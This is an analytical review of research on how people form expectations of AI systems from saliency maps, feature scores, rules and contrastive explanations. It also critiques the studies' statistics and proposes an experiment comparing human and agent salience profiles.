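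The human dataset is large only because it pools many people. Its 4.7 million choices came from 12,340 participants, about 380 each, out of more than a billion possible sets of three. No participant made enough choices to fit a separate embedding of this size. Keeping the group's dimensions and estimating only how much weight one person gives to each would need far less data, but it would miss any dimension peculiar to that person.

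Removing dimensions can explain a single similarity choice, but similarity in one task may not carry over to another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used several tasks to estimate how people and language models organise the same 30 concepts. The results were consistent across tasks for people but not for the models. Switching from words to pictures can also change an AI's similarity judgements more than people's. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people's similarity ratings of written words correlated at 0.73 with an embedding based on human choices about pictures. GPT-4o's ratings of words correlated at only 0.48 and 0.53 with its own ratings of two sets of pictures.

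A drone operator who wants to know why the AI turned left can't rely on an embedding of which objects the AI treats as similar, because the embedding doesn't concern that decision. A saliency map does, but it shows only where the influential pixels are, and it may be inaccurate. A memory model uses records of the decision and can predict what the drone or the operator would do if a tree were closer, but only if someone has already included distance to the tree in the list of features. An embedding of many drone scenes could suggest features that nobody had thought to list.

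## Experiments on how people form expectations of an AI

Common ground modelling uses a person's task model in place of her model of the AI. This works only if people expect an AI to decide much as they would. One experiment is directly relevant to this assumption. Others examine how people form expectations by watching an agent or reading an explanation.

### Projecting one's own judgement onto the AI

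In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto propose that people think about an AI much as they think about a stranger. Without other information, people assume that the AI will judge things as they do. When they see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given and revise their expectation according to how well the two match.

The theory has an exact form for saliency maps. Suppose a person sees an image x and a saliency map e, and has to guess which label c the AI gave the image. Her belief after seeing the map follows Bayes' rule:

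P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ_c′ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x)

P(c | x) is what she would have believed without the map, and the sum runs over all the labels she is considering. The term p(e | c, x) stands for how likely she would have been to offer this map herself as the reason for label c. Its formula is

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − s_c)]

where s_c is the cosine similarity between the map and the regions she would have marked for label c. It is 1 if the two patterns are the same and 0 if they don't overlap. The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's law of generalisation, according to which people treat two things less and less alike as the similarity between them falls, at a roughly exponential rate. The larger λ is, the faster this happens.

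With only two labels, a and b, the formulas reduce to

P(a | e, x) / P(b | e, x) = [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] · exp[λ(s_a − s_b)]

Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI labelled a picture "toaster" and a 40% chance that it chose "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the regions she would mark for a toaster and 0.7 to those for a quill, and λ is 5 (the numbers are invented). The odds in favour of "quill" rise from 0.67 to 4.9, so she now thinks there is an 83% chance that the AI chose "quill".

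If the saliency map resembles both of a user's own explanations equally, or neither, her belief doesn't change. The theory therefore implies that users learn little from a saliency map when the AI relies on something they would never have marked for either label, and these are cases in which they most need to learn something.

### Guessing the labels of 89 images

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 images and ResNet-50, an image-classification network that had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each image, participants chose which of two labels the network had given. One was the true label, and the other was the network's wrong answer or, where the network was right, a label it often confused with the true one. A group of 41 people saw only the images, and another 46 also saw saliency maps.

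Two more groups, of 65 and 72 people, outlined the important regions of the same images, one group for the true labels and the other for the alternatives. The researchers used the average drawings as the explanations people would have given and the guesses of the group that saw no maps as the prior belief, so they had to fit only λ.

People who saw no map expected the network to give the true label 73% of the time. The paper's regression gives these average rates of correct guesses:

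| | Without a saliency map (%) | With a saliency map (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network right (30 images) | 86 | 83 |
| Network wrong (59 images) | 33 | 47 |

The maps helped people anticipate the network's mistakes, but people who saw them still did slightly worse than a coin toss. For 33 of the 89 images, people guessed less accurately with the map than without it.

Across the images, the theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the accuracy of people's guesses. Much of this correlation probably comes from the prior, because anyone who predicts that people will mostly pick the true label also predicts accurate guesses where the network was right and poor ones where it was wrong. Two facts alone, whether the network was right and whether people saw a map, accounted for 65% of the variation in accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. The researchers had not preregistered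 the test that gave 0.86, but they had preregistered their six main hypotheses, and the results supported all six.

The more informative tests removed or replaced parts of the theory and measured how much worse it predicted people's guesses. The paper reports differences in squared error. The typical errors below are worked back from those differences and from the average effect of the maps, so they are approximate:

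| Version of the theory | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Full theory | 15 |
| Similarity replaced by the pixel-by-pixel difference | 16 |
| Saliency map ignored | 19 |
| Exponential replaced by a curve that doesn't steadily fall | 19 |

Including the comparison with people's own explanations modestly improves the predictions. Sampling noise accounts for part of the remaining error, because each figure for an image comes from fewer than 50 people. The last row is a weak alternative, since hardly anyone would expect people to treat a map of middling similarity differently from both a close match and a poor one. It still shows that the shape of the curve matters, because with the wrong shape the theory predicts no better than it would without the map.

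### What else could explain the 73%

These results fit the assumption behind common ground modelling, but they don't establish it. The researchers did not ask participants how they would label the images themselves. They inferred projection because people find such images easy and the participants expected the network to get most of them right. Someone who had simply heard that image classifiers are accurate would have made the same guesses.

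A task with several equally good answers could separate the two explanations. In the gridworld game with the predator, for example, players nearly always won whether they approached it head on or diagonally, so someone who only expects the network to play well has no reason to predict one approach over the other. If both the players who approach head on and those who approach diagonally predict that the network will do as they do, they are projecting.

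The drawings also measure people's own explanations less directly than the theory requires. Participants were told only to enclose the object for the true label. For the alternative label, they were told to enclose the regions "you believe the robot attended to", which elicits their model of the AI rather than their task model.

Another gap is that the prior, the drawings and the final guesses came from different people, so the study supports a theory only of the average participant. Common ground modelling requires that a person's own decisions predict what that person expects. If people differ widely in how they do the task, a group's average behaviour could match its average expectation even if each member's expectation had little to do with their own behaviour.

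### Learning what to expect by watching

Projection can describe only people's initial expectations of an AI, since they also learn from watching it act. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) modelled this kind of learning with instance-based learning, the theory of memory that common ground modelling also uses. Their model stores the observed moves of another agent rather than how the observer would do the task.

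The agents were reinforcement learners on a board of 11 by 11 squares with four coloured objects. Each agent was trained with a large reward for one colour, and the observer was not told which. The model used the objects an agent had taken on earlier boards to estimate which object was its goal. It then predicted the agent's first move on a new board and the object it would take. The researchers used default settings for memory decay and noise instead of fitting them to human data.

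Boards were simple if the preferred object was about as close as the nearest other one, and complex if it was at least four steps further away. In complex boards, the agents often took a nearby object that they valued less. The model's accuracy over 100 agents fell accordingly, where guessing would be right 25% of the time:

| Board | First move predicted correctly (%) | Object predicted correctly (%) |
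|---|---|---|
| Simple | 55 | 60 |
| Random | 45 | 53 |
| Complex | 34 | 35 |

The researchers then gave the task to 198 people, who watched 20 games before making predictions on six new boards. People also did worse on complex boards than on simple ones, and their average accuracy did not differ significantly from the model's on any type of board. Nguyen and Gonzalez conclude that the model's predictions align well with people's.

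The evidence for a close match is weaker than this suggests. The model's accuracy has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so the comparison could easily have missed a sizeable difference. The paper also compares only accuracy, and two observers can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. The model and the people may have reached similar scores in different ways, since the model trained on 500 episodes and had information about the board only through the agent's moves, whereas people watched 20 games and could see the whole board.

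People's scores on questionnaires about perspective-taking and other people's false beliefs did not correlate significantly with how well they predicted the agents. Being good at understanding people may not help much with predicting a reinforcement learner, although the test was short, with six boards per person.

### An agent that doesn't know what the observer knows

A second experiment adapted the Sally–Anne test, in which a child must predict where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. To pass, the child must separate their own knowledge from Sally's belief. In the gridworld version, an agent preferred the blue object but had to visit another square before going to it. Meanwhile, the objects sometimes swapped places, and the agent noticed only if the swap happened within two squares of it.

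The model predicted that agents that missed the swap would go back to the old location, as the reinforcement learners did. It failed with agents that moved at random. These agents seldom returned to the old location, so the model behaved as though they had seen the swap.

The experiment was a simulation, so it shows that a memory model can represent an agent's false belief, but not that people reason the same way. During training, the model received the distance of each swap and learned how often agents returned to the old location at each distance. It could therefore succeed by learning this pattern in the agents' behaviour, without a general concept of false belief.

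For common ground modelling, this still offers a way to represent a person's expectations of the AI, which the task model leaves out. A drone operator may know from the radio that a landing site has flooded, while the drone's map shows it as dry. She would avoid the site herself, but she may correctly expect the drone to land there. A model of her expectations needs to include what the drone can detect as well as what she knows.

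### Starting from projection and adding observations

One memory could hold both the person's own decisions and what she has seen the AI do. Neither study tests this, but the formulas for recall show how it might work. Suppose the expert in the StarCraft game has steered around a green beacon in 20 of her own games, and that each instance in her memory also records who was playing. When she predicts the agent, her own games mismatch on that feature. With a penalty of 2.5, as in the attacker model, each of her games has only 0.08 times the weight of a game by the agent. Leaving out decay and noise, the memory gives these probabilities that the agent will click orange in a blocked layout:

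| Blocked layouts in which she has watched the agent | Player not recorded | Player recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

Before she has watched the agent, the memory predicts that the agent will act as she does. This projection needs no extra assumption, because the recall probabilities always add up to 1. After a few games, the memory that records the player bases its predictions mostly on the agent's habits instead of hers.

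This version would also be less intrusive than asking her to predict the agent's moves, because a system can record which games it has shown her. But she may not have noticed or remembered what was on the screen, so a researcher would still want to check a few of her predictions. The size of the penalty also matters a great deal, and a researcher could estimate it for a particular person only from such predictions.

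### How people read feature scores

Two studies from Brian Lim's group at the National University of Singapore examined how people form an expectation of an AI from an explanation. In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), people predicted how an AI would classify wines, patches of forest or people's incomes from five attributes. Some participants got no explanation. Others saw *importance* scores, which show how strongly attributes supported the AI's answer, or *attribution* scores, which also show which answer each attribute favoured.

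The researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud and identified four strategies:

- **Sensitive features:** decide which attributes generally matter and ignore the rest, including any explanation.
- **Salient features:** look at the attributes with the highest scores and recall earlier cases with similar values for them.
- **Attribution sum:** add up the scores for and against each answer, usually by eye.
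- **Importance categorisation:** look for patterns in the scores and ignore the attributes' values.

They then wrote each strategy as an instance-based model. The strategies differ mainly in what the person stores and compares, such as the values of all the attributes she considers relevant, or only those with the highest scores for that case. In a further study, they collected predictions from 335 people online and fitted the models to each person's choices. About 14% of participants were best described as guessing.

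People varied most in how they interpreted importance scores. Between 37% and 39% of sessions fitted attribution sum, for which people had to recall or guess which answer each attribute favoured. Another 22–35% fitted the sensitive-features strategy, so these people apparently did not use the explanation. Only 3–7% fitted importance categorisation, which fails because an attribute can have the same score whether its value is high or low, even though these values may favour opposite answers. Attribution sum generally gave the most correct predictions, and the sensitive-features strategy did poorly.

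All the students in the first study who were given attribution scores added them up. This works well because the scores nearly contain the answer, but it does not necessarily teach anyone how the AI decides. On the forest data, people were right 95% of the time with attribution scores and 57% once the scores were removed, about the same as people who had never had an explanation (58%). On the income data, they kept more of the benefit. They were right 86% of the time with the scores and 80% after losing them, compared with 68% for people who had never had an explanation.

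### How well the strategies fit

The researchers compared CoAX with three machine-learning stand-ins for the user: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model and a small neural network. They used two measures, and lower is better for both. Negative log-likelihood falls as a model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made, and is 0.69 for a model that always gives two options equal probability. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) also penalises a model for each adjustable parameter.

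| Explanation | Log-likelihood score, CoAX | Log-likelihood score, best stand-in | BIC, CoAX | BIC, best stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.58 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance | 0.38 | 0.59 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Attribution | 0.31 | 0.43 | 25.7 | 21.3 |

CoAX fits people's choices more closely in every condition, but after the penalty for adjustable settings it is only slightly ahead in two conditions and clearly behind with attribution scores, where the paper's table still marks it as the best. The penalty looks odd because the two scores imply about five adjustable settings, whereas the paper lists three for attribution sum. With three, CoAX would have the best score, at about 19.8. Until someone checks the calculation, the log-likelihood is the safer comparison, although it favours flexible models.

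Simulated groups of CoAX users also matched the average accuracy of the human groups, with a correlation of 0.99. But the researchers had taken the simulated users' settings and mix of strategies from those same people, so this shows that the model can reproduce their results but doesn't show whether it would predict a new group's accuracy.

### Rules and weights

CoAX deals with explanations of individual decisions. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied explanations of an AI's general behaviour. A *weights* explanation lists a number for each attribute, and the user multiplies each number by the attribute's value and adds up the results. A *rules* explanation is a decision tree. The AI used six attributes to classify wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility, and the explanations agreed with it on 90% of the cases shown.

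The researchers listened to 24 students think aloud and identified seven strategies for two tasks. To predict the AI's answer, people followed the branches of the tree, did rough arithmetic with the weights, or relied on a general impression of which attributes pushed the answer which way. The other task was to change one attribute so that the AI would give the opposite answer. For this, people did the arithmetic in reverse, used their general impression in reverse, moved a value across one of the tree's thresholds, or repeated an earlier change.

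In the main study, 340 people did 40 trials of each task. Rules were useful while people could see them but hard to remember. On the mushroom data, people with rules predicted 79% of the AI's answers when the tree was on screen and 64% when it wasn't. Weights made no significant difference once people had learned them. On the wine data, people who had learned weights did better from memory than people who had learned rules (72% and 64%) and were better at changing the AI's answer (44% and 27%).

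The model, CoXAM, combines ACT-R's memory with a component that chooses among the strategies by weighing each one's likely accuracy against the time it takes. Across 12 conditions, its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 for predicting the AI's answer and 0.72 for changing it. As with CoAX, the researchers fitted the model to the same people they compared it with. For predicting the AI's answers, CoXAM had a better BIC than the stand-ins in every condition except one on the mushroom data, where a simple decision tree did better.

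CoXAM's simulated users give some idea of which strategies failed with weights:

| Strategy for predicting the AI's answer | Wine (% correct) | Mushrooms (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Rough arithmetic | 48 | 63 |
| General impression | 73 | 53 |

For wine, rough arithmetic was no better than guessing, which the researchers attribute to larger numbers being harder to multiply and add mentally. For changing the AI's answer, repeating an earlier change was the least successful strategy, yet the model chose it in about 43% of trials with rules because it was quick. These figures describe the model's choices; the researchers did not observe the 340 people's strategies directly, so a different set of strategies might have fitted their answers equally well.

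### When the explanation is the source of the mismatch

In both of these studies, the researchers tried to limit what participants could project onto the AI by choosing topics that most of them knew little about and replacing labels such as "poisonous" with neutral ones. Participants still made systematic mistakes about the AI, many of which came from how they used the explanation. They had all passed a comprehension test that another 165 people failed in the first study and 300 in the second, so ordinary users would probably misread the explanations more often.

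The same thing could easily happen to an explanation based on cognitive salience. People who see bars pointing towards or away from an answer tend to add them up. This works for SHAP values but not for saliences, which don't add up to the prediction. In the constructed predator game, the AI's salience for distance is −0.86 both when the predator is at 0.3 and when it is at 0.7. Someone who read the negative bar as evidence against waiting would predict that the agent moves in both cases, but at 0.3 it is more likely to wait. Showing only the size of the salience would avoid this mistake, but the display would then resemble an importance score, which people interpret in several ways.

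A system could separate such misreadings from mistaken expectations by asking the user for a prediction before and after it shows the explanation, as CoAX's training trials did. For example, the prototype display for the StarCraft agent gave blocking a negative influence on the choice to click orange. An expert who has watched the agent might correctly predict that it will click orange, then change her prediction to "go around" after seeing the display. She already knew the agent's habits, so more information about them would not help her, and the display needs to change. Comparing her play with the agent's would not reveal the problem, because seeing the display changes neither her play nor the agent's.

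## Whether explanations helped people to judge the AI

Printed Electronics Now reported at the project's start that PARC intended COGLE to let people understand and predict what an autonomous system would do. In COGLE's user study, people decided which of two drones was better for each mission and saw an explanation after each decision. Stefik and colleagues found that the explanations had only a small effect on whether people learned to pick the better drone by themselves.

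### What the drone study tested

COGLE produced three kinds of explanation. "What" explanations were narratives comparing what each drone did on a mission. "Why" explanations attributed the difference to the drones' competencies, which the team had worked out from counterfactual experiments (tests of how a drone would do if something were different). "Where" explanations marked risks on a map.

None of these compares a drone with the user. Suppose she picks a drone for its short route and doesn't notice a ridge in the way. The map may well show her the ridge, but it would show the same risks to someone who had noticed the ridge and misjudged something else. The salience display for the drone among the trees was an earlier prototype, and the abstract of the COGLE article doesn't mention salience profiles. The small effect is therefore not evidence for or against explaining an AI by how it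 differs from the user.

Stefik and colleagues attribute the result partly to the task. A mission's risks depend on how the terrain, the flight decisions and the mission's goals combine. If each factor had five levels, there would be 125 kinds of mission, and someone who had seen explanations for 20 of them would know at most 16%.

They propose giving the explanation before the decision instead. The user would then only have to apply it to the current mission, without generalising from earlier ones. The idea is plausible, but it came from reflecting on the results, and the study couldn't test it because its explanations came after the decision.

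Explaining first would also change what the study measures. A user might pick the better drone because the explanation lists its advantages, yet be no better at judging the next pair without an explanation. In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' forest task, attribution scores helped people only while the scores were shown. Researchers would still have to take the explanations away to find out what people had learned about the drones.

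### Predicting a game agent's next target

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with a simpler agent, in which 124 people with no training in AI were asked to predict 14 decisions by a reinforcement learning agent. The agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map and had to attack an object in one of the four quadrants. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage.

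At each decision, people predicted which target the agent would attack and then saw its choice. One group of about 31 people got no explanation. The others saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. The reward bars showed the agent's expected score for each possible target, split into six types, such as damage to an enemy fort. To make the saliency maps, the researchers changed one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the expected reward changed. The maps showed the size of this change but not its direction.

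As in COGLE, the explanation came after the person's answer, so it could only help with later decisions.

### Better descriptions without clearly better predictions

At the end, people described how the agent worked. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They also added or deducted a few points for details.

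The group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The paper's analysis implies a substantial gap of about 23 points, although individual scores had a standard deviation of about 31. Across all groups, people who saw reward bars did better than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The benefit of saliency maps was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

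The predictions don't show a similar benefit. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group got better over the 14 decisions. One of the two groups with reward bars was the most accurate on only five of the 14 decisions, compared with about seven expected by chance.

Part of the reason may be that the reward bars nearly reveal some of the ideas on the scoring sheet. Anyone who sees that the agent always picks the target with the highest total can write that it maximises its score. But they can't predict the next move from this unless they can estimate the bars themselves. Many people in the two groups with reward bars tried to do this, predicting the next explanation and then the action, but Anderson and colleagues found that it didn't necessarily help.

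### When more explanation did worse

At three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both explanations were the least accurate, and people who saw neither were the most accurate. At one of these, a person who saw both considered the agent's own health, then friends and enemies, then the enemies' health, and predicted the wrong target. Someone who saw neither correctly expected the agent to attack the weakest enemy.

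Anderson and colleagues attribute the pattern to overload. But even if the four groups had been equally good at predicting, there would have been about a one in ten chance of the same pair of groups coming first and last at three or more of the 14 points. The evidence for overload is therefore mainly people's comments and measurements of their effort.

People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps (a moderate effect size of 0.54). The group with both explanations also felt more pressed for time than the researchers expected from adding the separate effects of the bars and the maps. This second result is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the expected figure combines the averages of three other groups, each with its own sampling error.

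The combined display also contained more than the other two put together. It had 24 reward bars, each with its own set of five saliency maps, while the group with only saliency maps saw one set at a time. The study design therefore doesn't separate the burden of combining two kinds of explanation from that of having so many maps.

### Two faults in the same agent

The agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy on the map. At one decision, a tank threatened a friendly city, and most people wrongly expected the agent to deal with it. (The paper reports that 77% were wrong but also that only 19 people were right, which would make it 85%.) One person explained that "before attacking you need to save your territory first". This looks like projection, since it describes how to play well rather than anything the agent had done.

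None of the six reward types was for hitting a tank, which is probably why the agent was indifferent to tanks. People who saw reward bars did somewhat better when there was a tank on the map, but they had to notice that something was missing from the bars. Comparing the two memory models could show this omission directly. If the researcher had listed "an enemy tank threatens a friend" as a feature, it should have high salience in the person's model and almost none in the agent's.

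Common ground modelling would be less useful for the agent's other fault. During training, the agent sometimes attacked its friends at random, so it learned to predict penalties for damaging them. It still predicted these penalties after the random attacks had stopped, even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight of the 124 people described this fault, and all eight had seen reward bars. The fault hardly affected the agent's moves, so a memory model built from those moves would probably miss it. The reward bars could show it because they came from the agent's own estimates.

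### Asking people to review each decision

In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues look back on this experiment and several that followed. They came to think that people were spending much of their energy working out how to study the agent, so the team gave them a procedure adapted from the US Army's after-action review. The user says what she thinks should happen, watches what happens, explains why, and writes down what she has learned.

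The team tested this with people who knew strategy games but not AI, using an agent that played a game built in StarCraft II. Everyone saw the same explanations, but only some people followed the procedure. Those who did found significantly more of the flaws in the agent's reasoning and made significantly fewer false reports.

Dodge and colleagues didn't test the prediction question by itself. Their result still matters for common ground modelling, because a system that asks the user for predictions might improve her understanding even if its comparison of the two models were useless. In a fair test, every group would have to answer the same questions.

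### Alignment with people in general

The method in *Mental Model Alignment*, by Wan, Liu and colleagues, learns only from the agent, although the title suggests a comparison between a user's mental model and an agent's. It turns recorded games into a behaviour tree, a branching plan in which the agent tries plan A and switches to plan B if a condition fails.

To find the subgoals in plan A, a neural network learns to compress and reconstruct the recordings. The software then hides one step at a time and selects as a subgoal the step whose absence most damages the reconstruction. A second stage prunes the tree to make it easier to read. The link to human thinking is the general idea that people divide tasks into subgoals and can hold only a few items in mind, so two users with opposite misunderstandings would get the same tree.

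Ten people answered questions about the explanations. They got 85% right with the new method, compared with 65–75% for three alternatives, and rated their mental effort at 40, compared with 45–60. Wan and colleagues report no significance test, and a sample of ten is too small to give much confidence in differences of this size. The questions tested factual understanding of the explanations, not whether people could predict what the agent would do in a new situation.

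The paper's main measure divides the understanding score by the effort score, which gives 2.13 for the new method. An explanation that people understood half as well with half the effort would score the same, but would be a much worse basis for judging an agent.

### Explaining the difference from a likely human choice

A much larger experiment did use a model of people to choose what to explain. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) analysed the results of 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates, explaining that many people would choose resistance training but that pilates does more for flexibility.

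The system has two models with the same parts, much as in common ground modelling. Both score an exercise by how well it suits the character's fitness, goals and preferences. One model learned its weights from an expert's choices and the other from laypeople's. The AI was a simulation that gave the expert model's answer about 71% of the time and otherwise made a mistake a layperson might make.

Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 with one type of support, then five more alone. The results for the last five, adjusted for how people did on the first five, were:

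| Support during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32 |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39 |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41 |
| Contrast with the user's own choice, after she made it | 43 |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47 |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with a predicted choice than from the AI's reasons alone. The difference was 8 percentage points, or less than half a question out of five.

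For common ground modelling, the most relevant comparison is between the predicted and the random alternative, because they differ only in the model of people. The gap was 6 points and only marginally significant. Based on the reported effect sizes, a study would need roughly 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size, but these groups had about 135 each. The result is encouraging but inconclusive.

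Explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the user's own should have been the best informed, but the group that received them scored slightly lower. The difference was not significant. This group also got its explanations later than the others, and users who agreed with the AI saw only the reasons for the shared choice. The comparison therefore can't show whether knowing an individual's answer is better than predicting the average person's. It also gives little support, at least for learning, to Stefik and colleagues' preference for explaining before the decision, although people felt more competent and independent when the explanation came first.

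Buçinca and colleagues' explanations compare two exercises, not two sets of weights. An invented case shows why this matters:

| Feature | Advantage of swimming over jogging | AI's weight | User's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the character's fitness | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Suits her preferences | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| Suits her goal | −1 | 3 | 3 |

Swimming scores 1 point higher than the alternative under the AI's weights and 1 point lower under the user's. The exercises differ on all three features, so Buçinca and colleagues' method would mention all three. Comparing the weights would single out fitness, the only feature that the AI and the user weight differently.

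The study also measured how well people chose exercises rather than how well they could predict the AI. Someone could become good at choosing them without knowing when the AI was likely to be wrong.

### The experiment still missing

None of these studies compares a user's salience profile with an agent's and tests whether the comparison helps her predict the agent. A researcher could do this with the predator game in four steps:

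1. Each participant plays the game and predicts the agent's move in a set of positions.
2. The researcher builds memory models of the participant and the agent, with the same features and settings.
3. The participant predicts the agent's move in further positions. After each prediction, she sees the actual move and one sentence about how far it depended on a particular feature.
4. She predicts the agent's moves in new positions without any explanations.

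The groups would differ only in how the feature is chosen. The first group would hear about the feature with the largest gap between the two profiles, the second about the feature with the highest salience for the agent, and the third about a random feature. In the constructed example, the gap is slightly larger for goal angle than for predator distance, so the first group would learn that the agent ignores the angle, and the second would learn that it responds to the distance.

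The two rules will often pick the same feature, which would make any benefit harder to detect. Suppose participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and the first rule raises it by 5 points when the rules always differ. The study would need about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If the rules agreed half the time, the gain would shrink to about 2.5 points and the required sample would rise to about 560 per group. Choosing positions where the rules disagree would require fewer participants.

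The new positions should include many where the participant would make a different move from the agent. Otherwise someone who assumes the agent plays as she does could score well without learning anything. The right answers should be the agent's own moves, because if they came from a memory model, its mistakes would count as correct.

The researcher could build two models of each participant, one from the participant's own moves and one from their predictions about the AI. She could then use the first model to choose explanations for half the group and the second for the other half. If the explanations chosen with the second model worked better, a person's own moves would be a poor guide to what they expect of the AI.

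A variation could test the XAITK page's claim that the method can infer whether someone needs an explanation. Two groups could receive the same number of explanations, one when the models of the person and the AI disagreed most and the other at random moments. Anderson and colleagues found that at four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of people with no explanation predicted the agent correctly, so explanations there would have helped few of them.

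A fourth group would get explanations chosen with another participant's profile, to test whether explanations have to fit the individual. If this group learned as much as people whose explanations were chosen with their own profiles, a single model of a typical user would be enough, and nobody would have to record each person's play.
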